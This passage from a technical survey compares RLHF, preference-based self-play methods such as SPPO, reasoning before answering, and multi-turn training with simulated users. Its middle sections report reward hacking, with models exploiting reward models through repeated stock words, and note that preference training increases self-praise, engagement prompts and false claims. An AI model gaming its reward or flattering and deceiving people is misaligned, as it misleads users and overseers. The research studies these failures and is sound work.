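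The fixed-opponent model already beat the imitation model 94% of the time, so it probably had little left to learn from that opponent. The same blend beat RLHF in 60% of comparisons, while plain self-play roughly tied with RLHF. Munos and colleagues caution against treating this as a fair comparison, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

#### SPPO, a simpler version

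Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, simplifies the training. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then moves each reply's probability toward

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \approx \pi_t(y|x)\; e^{\eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t|x) - \frac{1}{2}\right)}$$

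A reply that wins half the time keeps the same probability. With $\eta = 1$, a reply that wins 80% of the time becomes about 35% more likely, and one that wins 20% becomes about 26% less likely. The new model then writes the next set of replies.

Wu and colleagues used 60,000 prompts and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Their version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 38.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges replies to user requests. Two modified models each gained more than 11 points on this test.

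A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, reached 33%. But *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that GPT-4 Turbo supplied both the preference labels and model answers for that training.

SPPO treats the preference model as fixed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead lets it change during training, and separates the cyclic part of preferences from the rest. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the size of each preference according to how similar the two replies are in meaning. Both methods still compare single replies, so they improve how training represents a rater's preferences but don't make the model plan further ahead.

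### Planning a reply before writing it

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used a preference reward to train models to plan within a reply. The model writes out its reasoning, then its answer. The reward model scores only the answer, but training reinforces both, so reasoning that leads to preferred answers becomes more likely.

Each model first imitated about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash and then practised on about 7,500 requests drawn from real conversations. For every model that reasoned, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a matching one that answered directly. The table gives the average on three chat benchmarks, all with language models as judges:

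| Starting model | RLHF, answering directly | RLHF with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning helped every model, though training without reasoning accounted for more of the total improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 10.1 points. Imitation and RLHF without reasoning added 25.7, and reasoning added another 8.2. People also compared replies from the reasoning and direct versions of Llama-3.1-8B to 50 requests. They preferred the reasoning version for 31 requests, a lead that could be due to chance.

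The models' planning also changed. After imitation, they usually outlined sections in order and worked through a checklist. After reinforcement learning, the best model first listed the user's constraints, grouped related ideas and then planned the details, often returning to revise an earlier part. This planning is still about what to write in one answer. The reward covers only that answer, so the model isn't rewarded for asking a question that would help two turns later.

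Reasoning that helps with mathematics did not automatically help in conversation. Four models trained to reason about mathematics averaged between 8 and 37 on chat and creative writing, while Bhaskar and colleagues' four models averaged between 42 and 54. The evidence that SPIRAL's self-play games improve general reasoning comes mostly from mathematics tests, and gains on those tests may not make a model better at conversation.

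### Multi-turn training in 2026

Training on whole conversations requires a conversation partner, and much of the 2026 work concerns simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training a user simulator, freezing it, and then training an agent on complete conversations with it. A task reward sets the advantages, and the simulator's recorded thoughts and reactions become coaching notes on individual replies. These notes show which turn went wrong, which a single score for the conversation does not.

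*TRACER* (2026) describes a customer simulator trained on real customer-service conversations and uses it to test how well models persuade simulated customers to buy. Models with better replies did not necessarily make more sales. A reward for reply quality would therefore favour different models from a reward for sales, as in the bicycle example.

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to self-play, because both sides of the conversation learn. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of messages without a separate reward model. In each pair, one message is better on several separate ratings. Each side's partner changes during training, as it would in a game, but the training signal is still a judgement of the messages.

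### What happens when training pushes a reward model too far

Long training moves a policy away from the text on which its reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on counselling replies and short stories. For counselling, the preferences came from clinical psychologists. The model trained for 200 updates of 512 replies each, or 102,400 replies in total.

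The reward model's score kept rising in both tasks, but scores on separate tests fell. On MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, the counselling model peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. On a creative writing test, the story model fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Language models graded MindEval too, but the scores declined with three different judges.

Much of the damage came from repetition. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is harmful in a single reply, and the reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not detect repetition across replies. In the counselling model, the rating for natural, non-formulaic language fell the most, from 3.29 at its best checkpoint to 2.52.

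More data did not fix the problem. Baldo and colleagues supplemented the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 aimed at the habits they had found, then retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy exploited it in mostly different ways.

Training over several turns did not solve the problem either. The counselling model held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell. But the reward was the average score of the individual replies, so this test does not show how quickly a policy would exploit a preference model that compared complete conversations, as in MTPO.

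Competing against a copy of itself would not be enough to rid a policy of such habits. If the preference model favours conversations that open with "Okay", a policy that uses the word beats one that does not. When both copies use it, neither gains an advantage, but either would lose by dropping it, so the habit is part of the equilibrium.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that change during training. A language model regularly reviews a random sample of replies with their scores and describes habits that the reward model seems to score highly. A second model checks new replies for these habits, and each one found lowers the reply's score by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the counselling model finished at 3.80, above its best score without penalties. The method requires two more language models and can find a habit only after the policy has started to show it.

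Models that reason before answering may exploit a faulty reward sooner than models that answer directly. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward for any answer that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 updates, the word appeared in 96% of answers from the model that reasoned and 19% of answers from the one that didn't. By 100 updates, it appeared in about 95% of answers from each model.

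### RLHF and self-play side by side

Whole-conversation preferences narrow the gap between RLHF and self-play, but the source of the reward remains different:

| | Standard RLHF | Preferences over whole conversations | Self-play in a game with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward measures | How much a rater likes one reply | How much a rater likes a complete conversation | The result under the rules |
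| How far ahead it reaches | As far as the rater can foresee | To the end of the conversation | To the end of the game |
| What another result costs | A label, or a cheap estimate from the reward model | A label on two conversations, or an estimate of it | Computation |
| How a policy can exploit it | Habits the reward model overrates | The same habits, and weaknesses of the simulated user | Loopholes in the rules, and conventions shared by copies |
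| What limits improvement | Raters' judgement and the reward model's accuracy | The same, and the realism of the simulated user | What the game demands and how the opponents play |

MTPO and self-play both reinforce early turns for a later result, so the horizon no longer clearly distinguishes the methods. With both, it is also hard to tell which turn mattered. For example, comparing two ten-turn conversations produces only one preference label for twenty turns. Neither method accounts for anything after the last turn, such as whether a customer comes back.

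Someone comparing two ten-turn conversations reads about ten times as much as someone comparing two replies of similar length, but still gives only one answer. A preference model can estimate the answers to millions of new comparisons without raters having to read them, but relying on those estimates leads to over-optimisation. The main practical advantage of self-play is that a game's score stays exact however long training lasts. The difficulty is designing a game whose score rewards something useful.

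The two methods also have different limits. A preference reward cannot reliably favour a skill that the raters or the reward model fail to notice. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, the average chat score of the reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B was 14.8 with a weak reward model and 39.0 with a strong one, a much larger difference than reasoning made. Preference training also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, from 75.6 to 57.1 with reasoning and 61.2 without. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this drop to the reward model, which has trouble recognising whether a reply obeys such instructions.

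A program could check for commas perfectly, just as it checks a move in a game. Self-play can find strategies that no rater would have thought to reward. But the model stops learning from it when a few fixed rules are enough to win, or when copies of the model learn to cooperate in ways that work only with each other.

#### Tone and honesty

Preference training directly rewards the manner of a reply. It can teach tact, which a game's score doesn't measure, but it also teaches whatever makes an answer look good. Bhaskar and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, the share of replies in which the model praised its own answer rose by 22 percentage points for their reasoning model and 11 for the one that answered directly. Offers designed to keep the conversation going, such as asking whether the user would like to hear more, rose by 23 and 18 points respectively. Self-play rewards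 neither such phrases nor good manners unless they help to win. In the hidden-role games, for example, villagers benefited from repeating each other's speeches word for word.

A model's honesty depends more on whether training penalizes false statements than on whether it uses raters or rules. A rater who cannot check a claim may reward a confident falsehood. In most of El and Zou's tests, training on a simulated audience's choices made false claims more common. Games that reward successful bluffing also reward falsehoods, by design. Whole-conversation preferences help only if the rater learns the truth before deciding. The car dealer's reward was the sale price, so a false claim about the car would have been penalized only if it lowered the price. A rater who compared conversations after the buyer had inspected the car could penalize the lie.

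#### No direct comparison at equal compute

None of the experiments covered so far compares RLHF with self-play in games on the same chat model with equal compute. The closest is SPIRAL's comparison with an instruction-tuned Qwen model. The two models had very different amounts of training, so the result does not show which training signal improves a model more for the same compute.

A fair test of self-play against standard RLHF would start both from the same chat model and have them generate the same amount of text. It would measure how well the resulting models bargain with unfamiliar people and how their ordinary conversation is rated. The test should also include whole-conversation RLHF, since standard RLHF would do worse partly because its reward covers only one turn.

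### Combining game results with preferences

Adding the two rewards can cancel both out. In the bicycle example, GRPO gives the firm reply an advantage of +1 from the sale price and −1 from the single-turn raters. With equal weights, the total is zero and the model learns nothing. With any other weights, the reward with the larger weight determines which reply the model learns to prefer, so the designer has to decide how many dollars of sale price a courteous reply is worth.

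One way to avoid this choice is to train only on pairs in which one conversation is better in every respect. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses this rule for its separate ratings, and the same rule could combine a game's score with a rater's. It would discard the bicycle pair, since each reply is better in one way, but keep a pair in which a polite refusal led to a sale at 80 and a rude one to a sale at 75. The model could then learn to hold its price without becoming unpleasant. However, many pairs would be discarded, especially when the two goals often conflict.

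Another way to combine rewards is to give each its own tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about equal numbers of chat requests, scored by a reward model, and mathematics problems, scored by checking the answers. Performance improved on both. This combines preferences with RLVR rather than self-play, but games could replace the mathematics problems. The model would practise bargaining for points in one batch and answering people considerately in another. It would still have to learn when each behaviour is appropriate, because both kinds of practice change the same weights.

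The best training order is less certain. There is good reason to start with a model that already follows instructions, because GPT-3.5 and SPIRAL's base models spent much of their early self-play learning the rules and the format. Game training could come next, with a KL penalty toward the chat model to protect its language. Preference training could then repair the model's tone, much as DeepSeek used preference rewards in the last stage of training R1.

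The only direct evidence from the self-play experiments on the order of training stages concerns mathematics. SPIRAL's model did slightly better when RLVR came before self-play than when it came after. This suggests that the order can matter, but RLVR on mathematics problems is not RLHF, and the tests did not measure strategy in conversation.

Putting preference training last also risks undoing what the model learned from the games, because raters who see only single replies may again favour the conciliatory seller. Labels on complete conversations would reduce that risk, because raters would see what the firmer reply achieved. Keeping some games in the last stage would also help, provided that developers test the model's bargaining both before and after preference training.
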